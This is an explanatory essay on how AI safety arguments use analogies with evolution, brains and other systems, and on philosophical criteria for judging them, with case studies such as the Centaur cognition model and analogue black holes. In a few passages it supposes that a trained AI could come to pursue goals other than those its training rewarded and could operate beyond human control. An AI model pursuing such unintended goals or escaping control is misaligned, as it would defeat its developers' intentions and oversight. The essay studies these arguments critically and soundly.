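# Analogies with evolution, brains and other known systems in AI safety arguments: how they are used and how to judge them

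## What an argument from analogy is, and why AI safety uses so many

In an argument from analogy, someone observes that two things are alike and that the better known one has some further feature, then concludes that the other has it too, or probably does. Writers on the risks of advanced AI often argue this way, reasoning from human evolution, the brain, other species and companies to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

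Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, yet humans want many other things, and many use contraception. By analogy, an AI that developers train towards one goal may come to want something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A critic's post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, calls the comparison their primary argument that current training methods cannot give an AI the goals its makers intend.

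Human evolution is the *source*, the familiar system we reason from, and a future AI is the *target*, the system we draw a conclusion about. A known similarity is that in both cases a process keeps whatever scores well, and nobody writes the resulting drives by hand. One known difference is that natural selection works on genes over many generations, while AI training adjusts a single network directly. The inferred property is a mismatch between what the process selects for and the goals of the system it produces.

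The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or some feature Q* similar to Q. Arguments about AI often need Q*. An analogy based on human contraception, for example, predicts that a language model will have some counterpart of that trait, and whoever makes the argument has to say what the counterpart is. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and that support may be strong or nearly worthless.

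### Hesse's two columns

A much older argument shows the form more clearly because it is no longer controversial. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid asked whether there was life on the other planets. He observed that, like the Earth, they all orbit the sun, get their light from it and are subject to the same law of gravitation. Some are known to rotate, so they must have day and night, and some have moons. From these similarities, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the planets might be "the habitation of various orders of living creatures".

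The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced a way of laying out such arguments in 1966, with one column for the source and one for the target. This is Reid's argument in that layout, with Mars standing for the planets:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
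| Known difference | nearer the sun, shorter year | further from the sun, longer year |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

The known similarities make up the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The negative analogy includes both features of the source that the target lacks and features of the target that the source lacks. People tend to forget the second kind because they usually start from a list of facts about the source. The *neutral analogy* consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. Life was part of the neutral analogy in 1785, and the argument was meant to show that it belonged in the positive analogy.

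Hesse also separated two kinds of relation in the table. Horizontal relations run across it and are similarities or differences between the systems, such as the similarity between Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations run down a single column and connect the features of one system, typically as cause and effect. Reid's horizontal relations hold up well enough, but his vertical relations are weak. Sunlight clearly matters for life on Earth, but it is hard to see what a moon contributes, and the list gives no reason to think that these features together are enough for life. Adding more rows of the same sort would make the resemblance look better but would do little to strengthen the vertical relations.

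### How developers make a language model

Filling in these columns for AI requires a rough idea of how current systems are developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the process stage by stage.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets the connection strengths, which may number in the billions. Training mostly uses *gradient descent*, a procedure that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one a little in the direction that reduces it. The procedure repeats these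 steps over a great many batches of examples.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" that has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it further, partly on examples of text they have selected for the purpose and partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or "reward", may reflect what human raters prefer, and for mathematics and computer code an automatic check can supply it. In both cases the reward is a number used to adjust the model. That leaves open whether the model comes to want the reward, the thing the reward was meant to measure, or something else, which is the question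 the evolution argument is meant to answer.

Another similarity between evolution and AI training is that developers set the scoring but do not design the drives that result. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a strong version of this point, saying that AI developers play the part of natural selection rather than that of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Another difference is that AI models are pretrained on human writing, whereas evolution had no existing body of human thought to train on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its constitution for them that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into the training. This is a developer's expectation rather than a measurement, but it concerns a feature with no obvious counterpart in evolution.

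Listing more differences does not settle the matter either. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this same comparison, one speaker grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences are relevant to the moral he draws. He may be wrong, but to answer him, a critic has to explain why one of those differences breaks the vertical relation.

### Three jobs for an analogy

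The analogies so far have all been used as arguments. Analogies also have other uses, and a good deal of confusion about AI comes from mistaking one use for another.

An analogy can explain an idea without being evidence for it. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, mention the teacher who tells novices to think of electricity as water flowing through pipes. Physicists know how circuits behave on other grounds, and the analogy only helps novices learn it sooner. If the analogy misleads at some point, the teacher can drop it without changing anything in physics.

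An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis worth testing. In 1934, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds to see whether they relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Once those results were in, they were the evidence for the drug, and the similarity to morphine hardly mattered.

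Sometimes, though, the analogy has to support the conclusion almost by itself. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of clay pots made by the Moche, an ancient people of Peru. Potters in Peru today mark their pots this way to tell them apart when several potters share a kiln, so the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. Since nobody can ask the Moche potters what their marks meant, this conclusion rests mainly on the resemblance between the old practice and the new one. If the two differ in some way that matters, we lose the main reason to believe it.

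Analogies differ greatly in how strongly they support their conclusions. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Within the limits of the idealisation, a value measured in the pipes gives the corresponding value in the structure. Reid's argument about the planets is near the weak end of the range. Discussions of AI risk often call an idea "plausible", which can mean either of two things. It can express a degree of probability, which each relevant resemblance raises a little. It can also mean only that the idea has passed a first screening and deserves a closer look, without assigning it any probability. A reader may therefore think a writer has shown that an idea is somewhat probable when the writer has shown only that it is worth investigating.

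The sentence "Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans invented contraception" can serve as an explanation, a hypothesis, or support for a conclusion. As an explanation, it shows a newcomer what it would mean for a trained system to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Someone who thinks AI will turn out fine can accept it, since it makes no claim about how likely the failure is. As a hypothesis, it suggests an experiment in which researchers reward a model for one thing, change its surroundings, and see what it pursues. The result will then count for more than the analogy. As support, the sentence is a reason to expect future AIs to have the wrong goals, so it matters a good deal whether gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the human outcome.

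"Training is nothing like evolution" is a serious objection to the sentence as support, but mostly irrelevant if a teacher was only explaining a term. Speakers seldom say which they intend, and some switch between the two. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares, as a guess, the impulses of present AIs to those of a squirrel. It then calls the squirrel only one possible example of how things could go wrong, adds that methods with no parallel in biology would probably run into trouble too, and goes on to the claim about natural selection. A reader can take the squirrel as an illustration or as evidence, and the two call for different amounts of belief.

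Even an analogy that only suggests hypotheses can do harm if a field keeps it too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as being like tuning forks and looked for the patterns of musical harmony in the lines of the light spectrum. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way, but the failure of the comparison was informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched and researchers begin to produce data that fit it.

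### Why the field leans on analogies

Reid warned that his own method, argument from analogy, can mislead because people naturally tend to think things more alike than they are. For example, ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies. They often dissected four-footed animals instead, assuming that their insides were close to ours, and later anatomists found many mistakes that resulted. Reid advised never relying on analogy where more direct evidence is available.

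AI safety lacks the most direct evidence. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have compared their position to that of somebody who has to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no samples to test drugs on. Scientists usually build a model, derive a prediction and check it against the world, but here they cannot do the last step. Trial and error doesn't work either, because engineers can correct a solution only after the problem appears, and with a sufficiently dangerous system there may be only one attempt. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that even indirect ways of gathering evidence about such risks typically require building powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. It therefore proposes searching for theoretical means as well.

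The comparison with the disease is less exact than it once was, because capable systems now exist and people can study them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report also found that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation, so this judgement may become outdated. It describes the evidence on risks from future capabilities as a mixture of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

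Researchers have roughly three strategies for learning about a system they cannot yet observe, and a single project may combine them.

- They can experiment with current systems, see how these fail and try to fix them, in the hope that some of the lessons will carry over to more advanced ones. Most of what people call AI safety research is of this kind.
- They can reason about idealised agents. Here one starts from a theory of rational choice or belief and works out how a perfect reasoner would behave in the limit. The results can be very clear, but it is hard to connect them with anything one can measure.
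- They can learn from natural intelligence, that is, from evolution, animals, human minds and human societies.

Most of the analogies that people argue about belong to the last of these. Minai (2025), for instance, argues in *Position Paper* that expectations about the safety of artificial general intelligence should draw much more on the intelligence of animals and especially humans, which he regards as the only existing example of general intelligence. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extends to AI the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. It suggests that building up capabilities progressively, as evolution did, may be easier than copying the finished product.

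The other two strategies also rely on analogy. A present-day language model is a source when somebody uses it to predict a future one. Its great advantage is that developers make both in much the same way, but the future system may matter precisely because of abilities the present one lacks. An idealised agent is also a stand-in, and somebody has to argue that real systems will come to resemble it. The choice is therefore mostly between sources, and there are many. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by Matthijs Maas, describes a non-exhaustive list of 55 analogies for AI and discusses the risks of using them unreflectively in law and regulation.

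The source a person chooses for an analogy can greatly affect their conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructed, step by step, the reasoning of two computer scientists with opposing views of AI risk, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects developers to make AI safe by improving its guardrails as the technology gradually advances. Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly do not dispute the current facts. The study found that they disagree about, among other things, which analogy best captures the nature of AI safety.

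## First step: which way the inference runs and whether its conclusion can be checked

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about an AI that nobody has built, so they cannot settle the matter by examining it. Neuroscientists who disagree about whether an artificial network resembles the brain, by contrast, can examine brains to check their claims. Both disputes compare something natural with something artificial, but the first uses the natural system to draw conclusions about the artificial one, while the second uses the artificial system to draw conclusions about the natural one.

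When someone forecasts future AI from human evolution, the source of the analogy is the familiar thing. In scientific modelling, the source is often an artificial system that researchers build to explain something they can already observe, such as how the visual cortex responds to a photograph. *Knowledge Transfer in Cognitive Systems Theory* (Beebe, 2020) describes modelling this way, as a transfer of knowledge from the model, which is the source, to the target.

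The difference is clearest when a prediction is wrong. Suppose a network's activity implies that a certain patch of cortex will respond strongly to faces, and the patch does not. The next recording reveals the mistake, and the modeller fixes the network or drops it. Now suppose someone wrongly infers from human upbringing that a future AI will absorb its makers' values. Nobody can check this until the AI exists, so the mistake can influence research and policy for years. A mistaken warning can last even longer, because if people heed it and never build the system, nobody finds out that it would have been harmless.

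This is why people judge models and analogies by different standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones observed that we evaluate an analogy by how similar its source and target are, and a model by how well it makes sense of the data about its target. A poor resemblance therefore matters little if a model predicts well. We have no such data about future AI, so a forecast about it has to rely on the resemblance.

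A *checkable target* is one that people can observe now, so they can test the prediction on it. Whether an observation is enough depends on the conclusion they want to test. Anyone with the right equipment can check whether a network predicts the firing of a nerve cell, but the same measurement may not settle the further question of whether the network works in the same way as the brain.

### Neural networks as models of the brain

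To compare a network with a brain, researchers record brain activity while a person or animal looks at pictures, or while a person reads sentences. They use electrodes or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They then give the network the same pictures or sentences and record how active each unit becomes.

The next step is a linear regression. For each recording site, it finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the recorded activity. Researchers fit the weights on one part of the data and use them to predict the brain's responses in another part. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the network's score. Brain responses vary even when the same stimulus is repeated, so even a perfect model would score below one. Many studies therefore estimate the highest achievable score,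 called the noise ceiling, and compare the network's score with it.

Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues made this approach prominent in 2014. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They had trained their network only to sort images into categories, without using any neural recordings. Weighted sums of units in its top layer still predicted about half of the explainable variation in the recordings, and an intermediate layer best matched an earlier visual area. Across many networks, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict the cortex better.

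Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language in 2021, comparing 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. The best models came close to the noise ceiling on some recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the brain better, which the researchers took as a sign that prediction also shapes language processing in the brain.

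Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin object to the logic of that last kind of step. A network that worked as the brain does would predict the brain's activity, but predicting that activity doesn't show that a network works as the brain does. A quartz watch predicts the position of a pendulum clock's hands almost perfectly, even though the two keep time by different mechanisms.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues make a related criticism of the pictures used in such studies. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture may score well as a model of a brain that relies on shape. An experimenter can separate the two, for example by giving the outline of a cat the skin of an elephant. Many networks trained on photographs classify such a picture as an elephant, while people see a cat.

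Defenders of the networks reply that this is a reason to add harder experiments to the tests and keep whichever networks pass. They also point out that a network gives a definite prediction for any picture, which few verbal theories of vision can do. This seems right as a defence of the method, but the defenders are conceding that a high score on photographs doesn't show whether a network uses the same mechanism as the brain. Both sides can make progress on that question by running the experiment with the elephant-skinned cat.

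### Centaur, a model of human choices

The same argument resumed on a larger scale in 2025, over a model of how people behave in psychological experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The team rewrote the data from 160 experiments as text, trial by trial, to create Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices.

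The team left Llama's connection strengths fixed and trained a small additional set, 0.15% as many, to predict each participant's choices. Only errors on the participants' responses counted in training, so training did not reward predicting the instructions. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and kept the rest for testing.

The main measure is the negative log-likelihood, which for each response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A lower average is better. The team compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models developed by cognitive scientists for particular tasks.

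| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An average of 0.44 means that a model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, while 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur's advantage is moderate but consistent. With new participants, it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The logic test had no specialised model for comparison, because Psych-101 contains no related problems that could be used to fit one.

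Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play through whole tasks with its own choices fed back in. In a task that involved choosing between two uncertain sources of reward, it earned 54.12 on average and people earned 52.78. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial player with matched statistics. People had also struggled to predict the artificial player.

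The evidence from the brain is weaker. In fMRI data from 94 people doing one of the decision tasks, Centaur's internal activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's did, although Centaur had never trained on brain data. It also predicted them better than the internal variables of a conventional cognitive model, but the team attributed this to the greater expressiveness of Centaur's activity. That advantage is hard to interpret because a regression can fit the recordings better when it has a richer set of inputs. The comparison with Llama is more informative because the two networks are nearly the same size. A second study used recordings of five people who each read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's overall gain in correlation was 0.007, with a confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and no single layer showed a significant gain.

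Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who had no part in the work, was impressed. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*) that Centaur was the first model to do all these kinds of task just as a human subject would. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept the predictions but reject the conclusion. They argue that Centaur is on a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for what happens in the mind.

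Orr and colleagues' best argument is that Centaur could also have been trained to fit behaviour that people don't show. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists of words to be easier to remember than short ones. Evidence that people did behave like that would count against such a theory, but Centaur could be trained to fit it just as well. Orr and colleagues conclude that we can learn little from Centaur's success about why people behave as they do. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player doesn't answer this argument, because that test doesn't show what Centaur could have learned from data other than the human data it was trained on.

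They also note that many of the original experiments used pictures or strict timing, while Centaur received a description in words. A fair comparison would require giving people the same written version, which the Centaur team had not done.

Other critics looked for cases where Centaur behaves differently from people. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models. But Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported success with response times, but they used an indirect method, predicting how long people took over a choice from Centaur's uncertainty about it. That relation could hold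 even if the reaction times Centaur gives when asked are nothing like a person's.

In the most telling test, reported by Neuroscience News, researchers told Centaur to "Choose Option A", but it kept picking the answers that would have been correct in the tasks it had trained on. A cooperative person would have picked A. The study, which Live Science dates to January 2026, about half a year after Centaur's publication, suggests that Centaur relies more on people's habits than on what the instructions mean. The results with magic carpets and a third option, where those habits carry over from one version of a task to the next, still stand. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes from its own analysis that anyone evaluating such a model has to look carefully at what it trained on.

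The best defence of Centaur is that a model can be useful without sharing a mechanism with its target. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this using an experiment in which people chose between two products based on four expert ratings. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in text, to explain the choices. One of its proposals was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break a tie.

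As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The team therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7. The new rule about human decisions is short, a person can read and test it, and it doesn't depend on Centaur thinking as people do. The team used Centaur only to find where the old rule failed, and could do so because they had the human choices to compare with.

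### Fluids that stand in for black holes

Sometimes researchers can build the model but cannot test the target directly. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off faint thermal radiation. Nobody has detected it, and nobody is likely to detect it from any known black hole, because its temperature would be millions of times lower than that of the microwave background that fills the universe.

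In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying a counterpart of Hawking radiation in a fluid. If water drains from a bath faster than sound can travel up through it, sound from a loudspeaker below the plughole can't escape, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", meaning a mute one. Under suitable conditions, the equations for sound waves in the moving fluid have the same form as those Hawking used for fields near a black hole, so the fluid should emit sound waves that correspond to Hawking radiation.

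Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this in 2016 in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave collectively as a quantum fluid. Hawking's effect produces particles in pairs, one on each side of the horizon, and Steinhauer detected the radiation indirectly, by measuring the quantum link between the partners. No one could do that with a black hole, because one partner is lost from view. He later reported the radiation's temperature (2019) and how it develops over time (2021). Later work, such as *Emergence of volume-law scaling for entanglement negativity from the Hawking radiation* (2026), builds on these results.

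Steinhauer has spoken of experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, but the physicist Daniel Harlow has called such experiments amusing feats of engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes". Philosophers have since worked out what would have to be true for either to be right.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg published the case for confirmation in 2017. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) restates it in Bayesian terms, as a question of how evidence should raise or lower a probability. It first concedes that if all we have is two sets of equations with the same form, detecting the effect in the fluid should not change our confidence about black holes at all. The match might be a coincidence between two quite different subjects.

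They add a *universality argument*, a reason to think that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. Hawking's calculation has a known weak point. When the radiation is traced back to the horizon, its wavelengths become so short that the theory he used should no longer apply. The fluid has the same problem, because its waves become shorter than the distance between molecules, and at that scale the fluid can't be treated as continuous. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argued in 2005 that, under certain conditions, this fine detail makes almost no difference to the radiation. If the effect appears in water, condensates and optical materials, which are very different at the smallest scale, that supports the claim that fine detail doesn't matter in general. If that claim is right, there is more reason to trust Hawking's calculation.

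Let *X* be the claim that fine detail doesn't matter, and *M* the claim that Hawking's theoretical framework correctly describes real black holes. The algebra of Dardashti and colleagues then comes down to this:

increase in P(*M*) = increase in P(*X*) × [P(*M* if *X* is true) − P(*M* if *X* is false)]

Suppose somebody starts by giving *X* a probability of 0.7, and would give *M* 0.9 if *X* were true and 0.1 if it were false. Their starting probability for *M* is then 0.66. If a fluid experiment raises their probability for *X* to 0.85, their probability for *M* rises to 0.78. Further experiments in other materials can at most make them certain of *X*, so their probability for *M* can't rise above 0.9. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation. In the cases they plotted, three or four successful experiments in different materials could be enough to reach it when the probability of *X*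 started above 0.5. They conclude that no number of fluid experiments, however varied, would prove that black holes radiate.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument begs the question. To draw a conclusion about black holes from the fluid, one has to assume that real black holes obey the equations Hawking used, which is what physicists wanted to find out. Hawking radiation follows from those equations, so assuming them already assumes the radiation.

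Crowther and colleagues separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that anything that obeys this theory will radiate, which fluid experiments can support. The second is that actual black holes radiate, and testing that would require access to a black hole. Physicists also learn about a pendulum from an electrical circuit that obeys the same equation, but in that case they can check that both obey it. Crowther and colleagues think this access separates an ordinary experiment from an analogue one. If astronomers confirmed that the theory applies to black holes, fluid experiments could become ordinary evidence about them.

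In terms of the formula, they are disputing the size of the bracketed term. A person who has other reasons to doubt Hawking's framework might give *M* a probability of 0.3 if *X* is true and 0.2 if it is false. No experiments could then raise the probability of *M* by more than a tenth of the initial doubt about *X*. But the increase is zero only if *X* makes no difference to *M*, which is hard to believe when the fine-detail problem is one of the main known weaknesses of the calculation. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) takes a position between the two camps and treats these experiments as limited but non-negligible evidence. That seems about right, although experiments on fluids cannot show how large the bracketed term is. Dardashti and colleagues themselves say that their theorem does not validate the framework of analogue simulation.

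The fluid experiments produce new data, but most analogies about AI only rearrange facts that everybody already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves a Bayesian with nothing new to update on. For example, the human use of contraception may be a reason to examine a hypothesis about AI more closely, but it is not a new observation that supports the hypothesis.

### Which difference matters more

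Analogies can therefore differ in two ways: whether the source is natural or artificial, and whether anyone can check the conclusion on the target.

| | Checkable target | Uncheckable target |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural source** | Animal tests of a painkiller, as a guide to its effect on people | Human evolution, as a guide to what a future AI will want |
| **Artificial source** | A neural network, as a model of the visual cortex | A flowing fluid, as a stand-in for a black hole |

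Whether the target can be checked matters much more for trust. Rats and neural networks have little in common, but researchers can trust either as far as its predictions have held up, and can test where those predictions fail. The fluid analogy for black holes has advantages that no analogy with evolution can match, including equations of the same form and an experiment that can be repeated in several materials. Yet competent people still disagree about whether it supports any conclusion about black holes.

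An artificial source makes it easier to learn what causes what within the source, because experimenters can change one feature at a time and see whether the effect disappears, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without language to see what people would have wanted. But these experiments don't test the *bridge assumption*, the claim that the same relation also holds in the target. The same goes for "model organisms", present-day AI models in which researchers deliberately produce a suspected failure to study it, whenever the conclusion is about a future system.

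A target can also move from one column to the other, because each new AI system turns some forecasts into testable claims. A general argument about trained minds also often implies something about existing models. For example, if evolution is a good guide to how training shapes goals, systems trained by reward should already show some mismatch between the reward and their goals. It is fair to ask anyone who draws an analogy about future AI for a prediction of this kind. If they have none, the argument depends entirely on the bridge assumption.

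## Second step: how to test a single analogy

When nobody can yet check an analogy's conclusion, we have to judge the bridge assumption from what we already know about the source and the target. The obvious way is to count likenesses and differences, since each likeness makes a further likeness more probable and each difference makes it less so. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. In 1956 Roy Harrod spelled out the idea behind this, which is to treat the known properties as a random sample of all the properties. If the two things share most of the properties in the sample, they probably share most of the rest.

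The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two problems with judging an analogy by the ratio of likenesses to differences. First, nobody knows how to count properties. A brain and a neural network both learn from experience, and one can count that as a single likeness or split it into five, which changes the ratio without changing any fact. Second, nobody draws the properties at random. An advocate of the analogy thinks of likenesses and a critic thinks of differences, so the ratio depends largely on who does the counting.

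Even a perfect count of similarities would not help if they had nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, who questioned the emphasis on similarity of form in his 1964 paper *Models, Analogies, and Theories*, illustrated this by comparing swans of the same colour with line segments of the same length. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of line segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour commonly live in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of the same length are also found in groups, because the shared features don't explain why swans flock.

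Logic textbooks therefore add other guidelines. For example, causal similarities count for more than others, and a modest conclusion needs less support than a bold one. But the guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument for life on other planets fairly plausible because its conclusion was so modest, whereas Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

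### Matching structures

Another approach, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 and called structure-mapping, looks at how the shared features fit together rather than how many there are. An atom can be like the solar system even if electrons do not resemble planets, as long as an electron is related to the nucleus as a planet is to the sun. Gentner's *systematicity principle* holds that a feature is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a system of connected relations, such as a chain of causes, than if it stands alone. Gentner and her colleagues built a computer program that finds the best match between two descriptions and fills in what is missing from the description of the target.

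There is good evidence that people think this way. Gentner reviews it in *Analogy* (2025) and finds that people prefer connected systems of relations to isolated relations. But she treats the resulting inferences only as candidates, which we still have to check against what we know about the target.

Systematicity can be a misleading guide to whether a conclusion is true. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than today, and probably more favourable to life. But present-day Mars is the better structural match, because it is freezing like Antarctica and temperature is causally connected to life. The systematicity principle therefore implies that the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars now than for life on ancient Mars. This is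 backwards, because the microbes survive despite the cold. We could repair the match by recording which causes help life and which hinder it, but then we would be relying more on our knowledge of biology than on the structure.

People tend to find analogies through surface resemblance, which is another reason for caution. In an experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to argue for something by comparing it with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when the situation had the same underlying structure and little surface resemblance. Similarly, a chatbot that writes in the first person will remind people of a human being, whether or not it works like one.

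### What makes a likeness relevant

Mary Hesse arranged analogies in two columns and thought that an analogy needs the right connections within each column. Under her *causal condition*, the shared features must be causally related to the inferred feature in the source, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. This condition rules out the swan example. Her *no-essential-difference condition* adds that the target must not lack the essential properties and causal relations of the source. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. A fluid keeps its total quantity as it flows, but by the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Hesse therefore considered the analogy unacceptable.

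Both conditions also exclude good arguments. Mathematicians use analogies all the time, even though mathematical relations aren't causal. Hesse also decides which differences are essential before asking what the analogy is for. The fact that heat can turn into work ruins an argument about steam engines, but it hardly matters for predicting which end of an iron bar will warm up first.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general conditions are enough to identify a good analogy. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he lists analogies that looked good and failed. Dark patches on the Moon resemble seas, and lines on Mars resemble canals. Light is a wave, like sound, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed it must also travel through a medium, which they called the ether. Requiring a causal connection would not have prevented this mistake, because sound does depend on the air that carries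 it.

In Norton's view, an analogy is justified by a particular fact that is true of both systems, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, beyond the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew until they joined the sunlit part. On Earth, the rising sun likewise lights the mountain tops before the plains. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight form shadows in the same way in both places. Given this fact, simple geometry shows that the bright points are high ground, and Galileo estimated that the highest rose about four miles. The comparison with the Earth was convenient but not necessary. He could have compared the Moon to a head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

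Norton thinks we should strengthen an analogy by investigating this fact, as engineers do with the Reynolds analogy. When hot gas flows through a pipe, friction slows it and the wall cools it. If the same process carries both momentum and heat to the wall, engineers should be able to calculate a measure of the heat transfer, *St*, from a measure of the friction, *f*, using the equation *f*/8 = *St*. This would be useful because friction is much easier to measure. Engineers tested the equation and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

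Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, accepts this account for Galileo but not for analogies in general. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), he objects that people often use an analogy in the hope of finding the covering fact. Galileo already knew how shadows work, but someone who argues from human evolution to AI has no established law that covers both, and much of the dispute is about whether such a law exists. We can use Norton's advice to decide what to look for, but not to judge how good the argument is before we have found it.

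Bartha therefore keeps general conditions but makes them looser than Hesse's:

- *Prior association*: in the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one. It may be a cause, but it can also be a mathematical proof, an explanation or a strong correlation.
- *Potential for generalization*: there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

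The features the connection depends on are the *critical features*. If we know that the target lacks one of them, we have found a *critical disanalogy*, and the argument fails. Other differences don't matter, however striking.

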